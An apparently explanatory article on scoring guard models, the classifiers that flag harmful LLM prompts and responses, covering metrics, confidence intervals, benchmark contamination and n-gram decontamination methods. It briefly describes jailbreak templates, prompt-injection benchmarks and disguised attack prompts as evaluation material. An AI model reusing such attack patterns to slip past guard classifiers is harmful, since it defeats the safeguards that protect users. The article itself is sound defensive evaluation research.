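# Decontaminating and Locking Guard-Model Benchmarks Before Scoring

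## What does a guard model's benchmark score claim?

A guard model is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, sometimes naming the category of harm. It works alongside the language model that answers the user. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guard models to block harmful requests, hold back harmful answers, or pass doubtful cases to a person. Developers compare guard models by their scores on public benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people or other models have already labelled.

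Those scores can be too high for reasons that have little to do with the guard's quality. Decontamination counters this by removing the overlap between test items and training data, and locking does so by fixing the benchmarks, rules and analysis in a dated record before anyone sees a result. No agreed standard yet combines the two. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, guard evaluation has no common standard of any kind.

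### Prompts and responses

A guard model can check the main model's input or its output. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so blocking a prompt also avoids generating an answer. An output guard reads the response before the user does, and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama Guard*, the paper on Meta's guard, that they were the first to treat these as two separate tasks. They did so because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Their system uses one model for both tasks and changes only the wording of its instructions.

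Judging whether a prompt is harmful and judging whether the response is harmful often have different right answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 responses. A language model labelled the responses, after the researchers had compared its labels with those of two people on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels matched on only 50.46% of pairs, and most mismatches were malicious-labelled prompts that received a safe answer. Part of that gap comes from definitions, because in two of the four prompt sources "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for something harmful.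 A guard's good score on prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges responses, and readers need to know which of the two a score measures.

### From counts to scores

All the usual metrics come from four counts. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 items, where an item is one labelled example. Their percentages for Qwen Guard, a guard from Alibaba, scale to these counts per 1,000 items (rounding adds one):

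| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 460 | 88 | 548 |
| Safe items | 209 | 244 | 453 |

Recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags, is 460/548, or 0.84. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of safe items that it flags, is 209/453, or 0.46. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 460/669, or 0.69. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.76.

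Most guard papers report F1 first, but it is easy to read too much into it because the formula leaves out the safe items that the guard correctly passed, 244 in this case. A guard that flagged every item in this benchmark would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.547 and an F1 of about 0.71, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 guards that Harsh and colleagues tested. On a benchmark made up only of harmful items, a guard that flags everything gets a perfect F1.

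A score also depends on which items are in the test. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the underlying value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n items, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). A recall of 0.84 has an interval of about ±0.03 when measured on 548 harmful items, and less than ±0.004 when measured on the full 43,393.

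Mishra and colleagues show how an interval restrains a ranking. They fine-tuned five classifiers and scored each by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. One reached 0.885, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.93. The other four fell between 0.646 and 0.706 with overlapping intervals, and the researchers declined to rank them. (That is a cautious rule. Two guards scored on the same items can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.)

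### The benchmarks that recur

The same few datasets appear in paper after paper:

- OpenAI Moderation: 1,680 texts, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, drew from the web archive CommonCrawl and from model output, not from chats.
- ToxicChat: 10,166 real opening messages to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, of which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 7.1% toxic.
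- Aegis: prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, some with responses by the model Mistral, which twelve annotators labelled for *AEGIS* (2024).
- Aegis 2.0: the successor, with 34,248 samples and human safety labels throughout, from *Aegis2.0* (2025).
- WildGuardTest: 1,725 synthetic prompt-response pairs from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, covering both direct requests and jailbreaks (requests disguised to slip past safeguards).
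- BeaverTails: human-annotated samples in 14 harm categories, with labels for responses only.
- HarmBench: 400 harmful behaviours, all labelled unsafe. Some papers test guards on model responses to them as well.
- XSTest: 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe ones, built to expose guards that block too much.
- SimpleSafetyTests: prompts that *GLiGuard* (2026), the report on a small guard, describes as unambiguous safety tests.

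### A results table and the sentence drawn from it

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small open guards, has a results table typical of the year. The table below shows five of the ten models the report compares. Scores are F1 on prompts, in percent, and the sizes in brackets are in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark | WildGuard (7B) | Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | HaloGuard 1.0 (4B) |
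|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| Aegis | 89.4 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ToxicChat | 70.8 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Average | 85.8 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 90.9 | 92.1 |

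The developers conclude from this that the smaller model "attains the best average F1 (90.9) of any open guard we evaluate". The table supports this only in comparison with other developers' guards, because the larger HaloGuard model is also open and averages 92.1. The claim is otherwise carefully limited to seven benchmarks and the guards in the comparison. Later in the report, the developers use the same average to support a broader claim of "a new state-of-the-art point on the open input-guard frontier".

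There are several reasons to be cautious about the table's bottom row. The table has no confidence intervals, and two of its seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, barely separate these five guards. WildGuard's scores on six of the benchmarks match to the decimal those that Rao and colleagues published in 2024, so that column is either an exact reproduction or a copy. The larger HaloGuard model has an FPR of 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in one of the tables.

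A guard model's average score depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. *HaloGuard 1.0* weights them equally, whereas *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on guards that reason before answering, weights each by its number of samples. *RealGuard* reports a weighted F1 of 65.1 for Llama Guard 3 on five response benchmarks, but weighting them equally would give 71.7. The meaning of "F1" also varies between papers. *NExT-Guard* (2026) computes it for the unsafe class alone, while *GLiGuard* reports a "macroaveraged F1", which can mean an average over the two classes or over the benchmarks.

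### These items, similar items, real traffic

The score of 90.9 describes how one guard labelled a fixed set of texts, but most readers take it as a forecast of how the guard will do on texts it has never seen. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has terms for part of this difference. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

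Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because they also account for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. In the example in NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's work, some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ±0.03 worked out above is an interval for generalized accuracy, since it treats the 548 harmful items as a random draw from a larger pool.

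No interval computed from benchmark items accounts for the difference between the pool they came from and what users actually type. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where texts were usually much longer. Harm was also very rare in that traffic, with self-harm included in 0.04% of sampled user prompts.

Precision can fall sharply just because toxic messages are rare. Suppose Qwen Guard kept its recall of 0.84 and its FPR of 0.46 on traffic where 7.1% of messages were toxic, as in ToxicChat. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag about 60 toxic ones and about 430 safe ones. Its precision would drop from 0.69 to 0.12 and its F1 from 0.76 to about 0.21.

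### Three faults that break the inference

An evaluator can measure a change in the mix of traffic and correct for it. Three other faults are harder to detect from outside because they distort the benchmark score itself.

Leaked test items are one form of contamination. If a guard model has trained on the test items, or on close copies of them, its score partly measures memory. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists "a benchmark test record that seeps into the training pool" among the errors that silently raise a metric. Its defences include using only the published training portions of benchmarks and keeping all variants of a prompt in the same split.

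Those precautions are sensible, but they still leave a guard with an advantage on benchmarks that resemble its training data. The HaloGuard corpus borrows its phrasing from sources that include the training portions of ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 as well as WildGuard data, and two of the smaller model's three largest leads over PolyGuard-Qwen are on ToxicChat (12.0 points) and WildGuardTest (7.8). An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how large such an advantage can be. A classifier trained on ToxicChat's training half reached an F1 of 72.1 on the test half, against 42.7 for the same kind of classifier trained on six other datasets combined. No test items leaked in either case. The 72.1 is a fair estimate of how the first classifier would perform on more messages like ToxicChat's, but not on other kinds of messages.

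Another fault is making choices after seeing results. A developer who runs a benchmark, changes something and runs it again is fitting the guard to that benchmark, even if no item enters the training data. The HaloGuard team measured its models on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, at every major training iteration and used the results to adjust the training mix. The team nevertheless presents PolyGuardPrompts as a true out-of-distribution test, although it had become a development set, meaning labelled data whose results influenced the guard.

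Evaluators also make choices that affect the score. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues had to count as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe gives a recall of 83.97% and first place among the 14 guards, while counting it as safe gives 46.75% and tenth place. They argue that such content ought to be flagged, a reason that doesn't depend on the scores, but they also defend counting it as unsafe by citing the gain in F1. A reader can't tell from the paper whether they had the first reason before they saw the gain.

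The last fault is flawed items or incorrect labels. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent failures against its own safety policy and judged 731 to be mistakes in the benchmark. Correcting for these raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. Some examples are persuasive, such as a request for a joke about men that the benchmark labels harmful. But the team reviewed only items where the guard and the label disagreed. Items that both got wrong still count as successes, so this kind of audit can hardly lower a score.

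Labels can also describe something other than the text being tested. Harsh and colleagues state that they evaluate prompts only, yet about a seventh of their items come from BeaverTails, whose labels apply to responses. All of their safe items come from a dataset where "safe" means that an automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. The share of the benchmark labelled unsafe would be 90.6% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 24.5% with a cut-off of 0.7. The 209 false positives in the worked table are therefore disagreements between two classifiers, and it is unclear how often Qwen Guard was wrong.

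### Two senses of "uninspected"

These faults make the word "uninspected" awkward. It can mean that nobody has checked the items and labels, in which case a score on them may be worth very little, or that nobody has looked at the scores yet, which is desirable. A confirmation set, which is reserved before development and scored once after the guard is frozen, needs thoroughly inspected items and uninspected results.

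Benchmark items need to be checked before guards are scored, because checking them with a guard's errors in view mixes the two steps. WildGuardTest is a mild case of this. Rao and colleagues had three people label every pair, then ran GPT-4 over the set and re-examined the items where it disagreed with the chosen label. They also report GPT-4's score on the benchmark, so the answers of one of the models being compared helped decide which labels were re-examined.

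Keeping benchmark data secret protects the results but doesn't correct wrong labels. In July 2026, NIST opened a program that tests models on sequestered datasets, which developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This closes the easiest route for leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors such as the mislabelled joke about men, so whoever holds the data has to check the labels before scoring the first model.

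## What counts as contamination of a guard benchmark?

A guard can pick up information about a test item even if its training data doesn't include the test file. Its developers may have trained it on a translation of the item, on the older dataset that supplied the item, or on other requests disguised the same way. Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) reserves the word for leaks that give "a signal for the correct label" of at least one test example. It excludes training on test inputs without their labels and training on a benchmark's official training set.

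That distinction is hard to apply to guards, because a prompt's source often reveals its label. If a collection contains only attacks, anyone who trains on it will mark its prompts unsafe, with or without the benchmark's own labels. The broader meaning is more useful here: contamination is any route by which information about test items reached the guard before the test.

### How test items get in

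The most obvious form of contamination is a test item that appears in the training data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a report on a small guard model for Russian and English, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched their own training data for the benchmarks they had scored. They found 176 of the 1,964 Aegis 2.0 test prompts word for word, excluding matches without real content. They also found at least 27.1% of a Russian benchmark of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. This second overlap occurred because the team had used the benchmark's upstream repository as a training source.

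Outsiders usually have to guess from the scores. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used injection detector, reached a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps public data, and treats this as evidence of memorization. A perfect score is weak evidence by itself, since easy tests produce them too. It looks more suspicious beside a result from Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, where ProtectAI's version 2 detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, the kind that attackers hide in emails or documents. (Those may also just be harder.)

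Altered copies are harder to find. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard on English and Russian versions of the same 4,417 injection prompts. Their search found 27.1% of the Russian version in the training data but only 0.07% of the English one, because it compares words within a single language. They warn that the low English figure doesn't make the English items independent. They also used some rows from the injection repository as seeds for mechanically disguised training examples, such as ones with swapped characters, which the search can't detect either.

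Many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a reusable template, so a test prompt can share its template with the training data even when the request is new. Oblakov and colleagues found that the public templates used in one attack category of the benchmark S-Eval appeared verbatim in their training data, and their guard caught 99.6% of that category. WildGuard has a milder form of this overlap by design. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real chats and combined two to seven of them in each adversarial prompt. The training and test prompts draw on the same pool of tactics, so a test prompt can combine a new request with tactics that also appear in training.

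A benchmark can also be contaminated through the guard's base model, whose pretraining data may include public benchmark pages. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, describes an experiment in which researchers hid benchmark samples in a large web corpus and ran several text-quality filters over it. The filters that make training more efficient also tended to rank the benchmark samples higher. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, any benchmark page among them becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch.

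It is unclear how much this matters for guards. A quality filter may treat a page of harmful prompts quite differently. When Palavalli and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on summarization test data, it mostly did no better than a copy trained on similar text from outside the test set. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this is only weak evidence that similar text can help as much as leaked items.

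Synthetic training data can copy a benchmark's design without copying its items. To train WildGuard, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look dangerous, following the ten categories of XSTest, and they later tested the model on responses built around XSTest. For the game company Roblox's guard, described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) instead gave their generator a policy document and asked it to invent attacks. This keeps benchmark prompts out of the instructions, although the generator's pretraining data may still have included some.

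### One collection behind many datasets

The remaining route to contamination is a shared source, and a prominent one for guard datasets is a pair of related datasets that Anthropic published in 2022: its red-teaming data, which contains conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, and a set of human judgements about which answers were less harmful. Later papers don't always distinguish the two. Llama Guard, both Aegis datasets, WildGuard, BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and the guard for specialised fields in *ExpGuard* (2026) all draw on them.

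| Dataset or guard | What it takes from Anthropic's data |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The first user prompt of each conversation, for a labelled dataset of 13,997 examples |
| BeaverTails | Opening questions from the red-teaming data, combined with one other source |
| Aegis | Prompts from the harmlessness data, for training and test sets alike |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts from the same data, plus three other public collections |
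| WildGuard's training set | Prompts from both collections, including subsets that Aegis's training set uses |
| ExpGuard | 42,537 prompts directly, and more through Aegis 2.0 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Red-teaming attempts directly, and more through WildGuard's data |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Indirectly, through Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails |

*AEGIS* reports Llama Guard's score on the Aegis test set, but Llama Guard may well have trained on some of the same prompts. Outsiders can't count them because Meta has not released its training data. The scores don't show whether familiar prompts gave Llama Guard an advantage. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.930 on Aegis, against 0.845 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.664 on ToxicChat, but OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API also did best on Aegis. More than half of the Aegis test items are unsafe, against about 7% in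 ToxicChat, and a higher share of unsafe items raises this metric for any guard.

A guard trained on a BeaverTails question hasn't necessarily been trained on the response it must judge. BeaverTails labels each response together with its question, while WildGuard's training set took only prompts from Anthropic.

Still, a second dataset from the same family may add much less than its size suggests. ExpGuard's developers combined 30,007 training prompts from Aegis 2.0 with 42,537 from Anthropic. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,427 from Anthropic. Some of the removed prompts may have duplicated others in the same collection, so the reduction doesn't measure only the overlap between the two.

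Repetition inside a dataset can cause the same problem. The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but Ji and colleagues count only 99,734 unique pairs and 16,851 unique prompts. A random split of those rows will put the same prompts, and often the same answers, in both the training and test sets.

### Same-source tests

It is still acceptable to train on a benchmark's official training split, which dataset makers publish for that purpose. *Aegis2.0* sets aside 1,984 samples so that developers can train on the rest and compare their guards fairly. But for a guard trained this way, the test split is a same-source test, because its items come from the same prompts, annotators and definition of harm as the training items. The score measures how well the guard learned that dataset's version of the task. An independent test would use items collected separately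 from anything in the training data.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains one guard design, LR-GUARD, separately on three datasets and tests each version on all three. The scores are F1 for the unsafe class, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
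|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.00 | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuard | 82.28 | 88.87 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | 83.69 |

On each test, the version trained on the matching data scores highest. Scores average 86.9 when the training and test data come from the same source and 76.3 when they don't. Judged on Aegis 2.0 alone, the Aegis-trained version would look like the best guard, but it trails by more than 13 points on ToxicChat.

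Part of the gap reflects useful learning. The datasets define harm differently, and a company that shares Aegis 2.0's definition would want a guard that has learned it.

The off-diagonal scores aren't equally independent. Islam and colleagues count the WildGuard-trained version's score of 82.28 on Aegis 2.0 as out-of-domain, but both datasets include prompts from Anthropic. That shared source may explain some of this version's lead over the ToxicChat-trained one.

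The distinction also changes how to read claims of generalisation. Nandwana and colleagues say that Roblox Guard sets new records on benchmarks "like Toxic Chat and BeaverTails". The guard trained on BeaverTails data, so that record is a same-source result. ToxicChat is better evidence because it isn't among the three public datasets they list for training. Similarly, *GLiGuard* reports a WildGuardTest score for a guard trained on WildGuard's training set, next to scores on benchmarks with no such connection.

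Leakage, by contrast, means that the guard trained on the test portion. In their comparison, Oblakov and colleagues flag the Aegis 2.0 scores of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 because, they say, its training data derive partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlap the held-out splits. Deriving training data from the Aegis 2.0 training split would be legitimate (NVIDIA also made the dataset), so the leakage concern is the overlap with the held-out splits.

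The paper reports the scores without adjusting them for overlap. The Nemotron guard's F1 of 0.87 on Aegis 2.0 prompts is the highest of the 15 guards in the main table, but it leads four others by only one point, so even a small benefit from leakage could account for its first place. The paper flags this guard's overlap without giving its size. It reports an overlap of 21.3% of the same prompts for its own guard, so any comparison of the two guards on Aegis 2.0 uses two compromised scores.

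Another option is to exclude a guard from the comparison instead of flagging it. The Aegis team had earlier done this with some jailbreak-resistant guards because their developers had used samples from OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat to generate training data. Exclusion keeps affected scores out of the table, but it also prevents readers from seeing those scores and judging for themselves, as they could with a flag.

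### What changes when the answer is one bit

Contamination research developed mostly around tasks such as question answering, where a leaked answer can be long and hard to guess. A guard's answer is one bit, safe or unsafe, so it gains much more from recognising a kind of prompt than from remembering the label of one prompt, especially on benchmarks that contain only attacks. Memorising 400 independent yes-or-no labels would take 400 bits, but a guard needs only one bit for HarmBench's 400 behaviours if it has learned to treat text in that style as unsafe.

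Fomin tested how far this kind of familiarity goes. He trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 18 datasets that he merged into 17 for testing. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In the usual evaluation, training and test items came from the same datasets. In his stricter "leave-one-dataset-out" evaluation, he trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

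With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 to 0.912. This area is the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing. With three other models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so there was plenty of source-specific style to learn.

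The gap may not mean that the classifiers learned style instead of harm. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the overall result moved by only 0.1 points, and he doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. One-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap either, since it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Part of the drop must reflect attacks the classifier never had a chance to learn, because leaving out a dataset also removes the attacks that only it contains.

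For someone reading a benchmark table, the size of the error matters more than its cause. A near-perfect score on held-out items from familiar datasets was a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the datasets share a methodology, and a close relative of the omitted dataset may remain in training.

### Sorting contamination by the remedy it defeats

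In August 2026 a taxonomy appeared that organises these problems by what fails to fix them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types:

- **Direct**: the item reached the training data in some form, including a paraphrase or translation.
- **Derivative**: the benchmark stayed private, but the material behind its items was in the training data.
- **Temporal**: the model trained on data from after the event that an item asks about, so it can recall the outcome.
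- **Distributional**: the items are new, but their pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- **Acquired**: the model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

To separate direct from derivative contamination, they ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If so, it is direct.

Temporal contamination should be rare in guard benchmarks, since few safety labels depend on how an event turned out. Acquired contamination doesn't arise for a guard that reads a text and returns a label without using tools. The other three types cover the routes above, roughly as follows.

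| Route | Type | Does removing matching test items help? |
|---|---|---|
| The test item itself | Direct | Yes |
| A paraphrase, translation or disguised copy | Direct | Only if the search recognises the altered copy |
| A shared attack template | Distributional | Partly, if the template appears verbatim |
| A shared upstream collection | Derivative | Yes for copied prompts, no for shared style |
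| Pretraining on benchmark pages | Direct | Only if the evaluator can search the pretraining data |
| Synthetic data modelled on the benchmark | Distributional | Rarely |

The paper's central claim is that keeping a test set private deals only with direct contamination, and it later makes the same claim about cleaning a test set. For guards, the claim about cleaning is too simple, because cleaning can miss some direct contamination and can also remove some indirect contamination.

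Cleaning can remove some contamination that keeping a benchmark private would not have prevented. Aegis copied its prompts from a public collection, so keeping Aegis private would not have kept those prompts out of training data. That makes the exposure derivative by the paper's test, but an evaluator can still easily find the copied text and remove it. Angulo and colleagues list privacy and cleaning as remedies for the same type of contamination. This works when a benchmark's items are original, but guard datasets often reuse prompts, so one remedy can fail where the other succeeds.

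Cleaning can also miss direct contamination, which includes translated items. The search by Oblakov and colleagues missed almost all of the translated injection prompts. How well other search methods work depends on how they measure overlap.

The warning behind the claim still holds after both corrections. Even if a search found and removed every copied item, the benchmark would not be independent of the training data. The remaining items would still share the training data's style, annotators and definition of harm, so the same-source advantage would remain.

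It is also unclear whether different evaluators would classify the same case the same way. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply their scheme to published evaluations, but almost none of the documents discussed derivative or distributional contamination. The coders mostly agreed that these types were absent, but that doesn't show whether they could distinguish them from direct contamination when present.

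For distributional contamination, the paper recommends choosing a set of harmless alterations before scoring and reporting results on both the original and the altered items. With guards, the evaluator can run a sharper check by also changing the request so that the correct label flips. If a guard flags a harmful request inside a well-known template, the evaluator can put a harmless request inside the same template. A guard that flags both may have learned only the template. Oblakov and colleagues did something similar in training. Of the 84 role-play wrappers in their synthetic data, 78 appear with both safe and unsafe labels.

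### Should a guard train on every known attack?

Guard developers can reasonably object to much of this, because their job is to stop attacks and attackers reuse whatever works. A developer who omits known attacks from training to keep a benchmark clean leaves users less protected.

A released guard should train on every attack its developers know of, along with enough harmless look-alikes that it doesn't start blocking everything similar. But those attacks can then no longer measure how well the guard generalises. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only four of the 4,417 Russian injection prompts, but it had trained on part of that set, and its developers say the resulting recall of 0.999 is not an independent estimate of generalisation. The result is still good news for a customer who expects those same attacks, and a developer should rerun the set after each update to check that the guard still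 catches them.

A developer can have both by training twice. The developer first trains a copy without one family of attacks, leaving out its translations and close variants too, and tests the copy on that family. Then the developer trains the release version on everything. Because only the copy was tested, the result estimates how well the training method handles unfamiliar attacks but does not directly score the released guard. Repeating this for many families takes little compute for Fomin's simple classifiers, but it could be impractical for a guard that takes days to fine-tune.

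The alternative is to test the released guard itself on new attacks collected after training has ended. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause, but new prompts can also be harder. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs old and new prompts of comparable difficulty, or a guard known never to have seen either set.

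## How is a benchmark compared with training data and cleaned?

To look for overlap, an evaluator needs both the benchmark's items and the text the guard trained on, and usually only the guard's developer has both. The search starts with the steps that take the least work. The evaluator normalises the text, matches whole texts, counts shared word sequences, screens for near-duplicates, searches by meaning and finally reads the doubtful pairs. Few guard developers run every step, so it matters which kinds of copy each step can find.

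### Matching whole texts

Two copies of a prompt may differ only in capital letters or spacing, so the evaluator first normalises the texts to remove such differences. The evaluator then computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for different ones. Looking up a fingerprint is fast even in a very large corpus. Oblakov and colleagues used a standard hash, SHA-256, to remove exact duplicates from the training data of HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

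Even this simple check can find serious contamination. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish guard model that sorts harmful text into five categories. Before reporting results on six public Polish benchmarks, they lower-cased the texts, collapsed the spaces and looked for exact matches between the benchmarks and their training data.

| Benchmark | Items | Found in training | What the team did |
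|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded the benchmark |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded the benchmark |
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | Dropped the matches, kept 851 |
| BAN-PL (moderated social media) | 24,000 | 461 | Dropped the matches, kept 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept all |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Kept all |

PL-Guard, with manual labels and 200 real safe examples, would have been the best test available if the team hadn't trained on it. Its quality had made it attractive as training data, and they had added both of its test files to the training pool as ordinary sources. On PL-Guard, the guard reached an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text and flagged 1.0% of safe text. On PolyGuardPrompts-PL, where the search found no matches, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 35.7% of safe text. The gap shows how misleading the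 PL-Guard score would have been, though it doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and labelling.

The training pool included a file named "pl_guard_test", so reading the list of sources would have exposed the problem without any search. Reading that list is a sensible first step for any audit.

Finding no exact matches is much weaker evidence that a benchmark is clean than finding 899 is that it is contaminated. Górski and colleagues say that their check establishes "exact-text disjointness, not independence". KLEJ CBD comes from the PolEval corpus, which also supplied training data, so near-duplicates could remain among the 851 items they kept. They call the guard's result on those items zero-shot, but it is closer to a test on data from the same source as the training data. They found no matches for Gadzi Język, the 520-prompt benchmark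 used in their main comparison, but its prompts derive from a published English collection, and an exact search would miss a second Polish translation of the same prompts.

### Counting shared word sequences

To find partial copies, the evaluator cuts each text into overlapping sequences of n words, called n-grams. Let G(e) be the set of n-grams in a test item e, and G(t) the set in a training text t. The containment of the item in the training text is

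|G(e) ∩ G(t)| / |G(e)|

or the share of the item's n-grams that also occur in the training text.

Suppose a benchmark contains this prompt, labelled unsafe: "How do I get into my neighbour's home network without the password?" It has 12 words, so it has 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 word 3-grams. The training data contain "How do I get into my own home network without the password?" Three of the benchmark prompt's 3-grams include "neighbour's", and the other seven appear in both prompts, so the containment is 7/10, or 0.70.

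The overlap score depends on which text's n-grams are the denominator. If a 500-word web page quotes the whole prompt, the containment of the prompt is 1.0, but the prompt's 3-grams make up only about 2% of the page's. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on a language model that looks up text in huge corpora, describes a filter that discards a training document if at least 80% of the document's own 13-grams occur in the test data. That filter removes documents that consist mostly of test data but keeps long pages that merely quote an item. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, divides by the smaller of the two texts' n-gram counts, which catches a short text inside a long one, whether the short text is the test item or the training document.

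Increasing n makes accidental matches rarer but real copies easier to miss. With n = 8, the example prompt has five n-grams, and all five include the changed word, so containment falls from 0.70 to 0. With n = 13, the prompt is too short to have any n-grams. Long n-grams work well for web documents and exam questions, but many guard prompts are a single sentence.

Very short sequences cause the opposite problem. Oblakov and colleagues first compared candidate training rows with their held-out sets by four-character sequences, which removed 92–96% of the candidates. Such sequences are often just pieces of common words, so unrelated texts in the same language share many of them. The team then switched to a rule based on word 3-grams.

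Another way to handle common phrases is to give them less weight. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used a modified version of decon, a search tool released with the models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The modified version looks for sequences of 8 tokens in questions instead of the default 5. A token is a word or part of one. It counts rare sequences more heavily than common ones and removes any document that scores 0.85 or higher. It removed 88,625 documents, and no dataset lost more than 0.026% of its documents. Phi-4's developers instead kept a list of common 13-grams, such as stock answer options from multiple-choice tests, and tried not to delete text for containing them.

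Rules that discount common phrases need care with guard models. If thousands of training prompts use the same jailbreak template, such a rule would discount it as a common phrase, even though that template may be what the guard has learned to recognise.

### Short items and long ones

Containment is coarse for short texts. A four-word prompt has two 3-grams, so its containment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A greeting such as "hello there" has no 3-grams. An evaluator can require short items to match exactly, as Oblakov and colleagues did in their main search, or to match more closely than long ones, as K2-Horizon's developers did.

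The first option can miss short prompts with one changed word, so Oblakov and colleagues added a second search that covered items of five words or more. It found 11 further items with a containment of at least 0.7 in their main Russian test set. All were stock greetings or a string of filler text, so the stricter treatment of short items had missed little of importance there.

*Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of language models for studying memorization, uses different searches for short and long passages. Its developers planned to insert chosen passages into the training data a known number of times, so they needed to find any copies already there. For passages of up to 40 tokens, they searched for the whole text. For longer passages, they searched for sequences half the passage's length, with a new sequence starting every quarter of the passage's length. A copy with one edited sentence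 can therefore still match on another part.

The rules in use differ so much that "we decontaminated the data" says little without the details.

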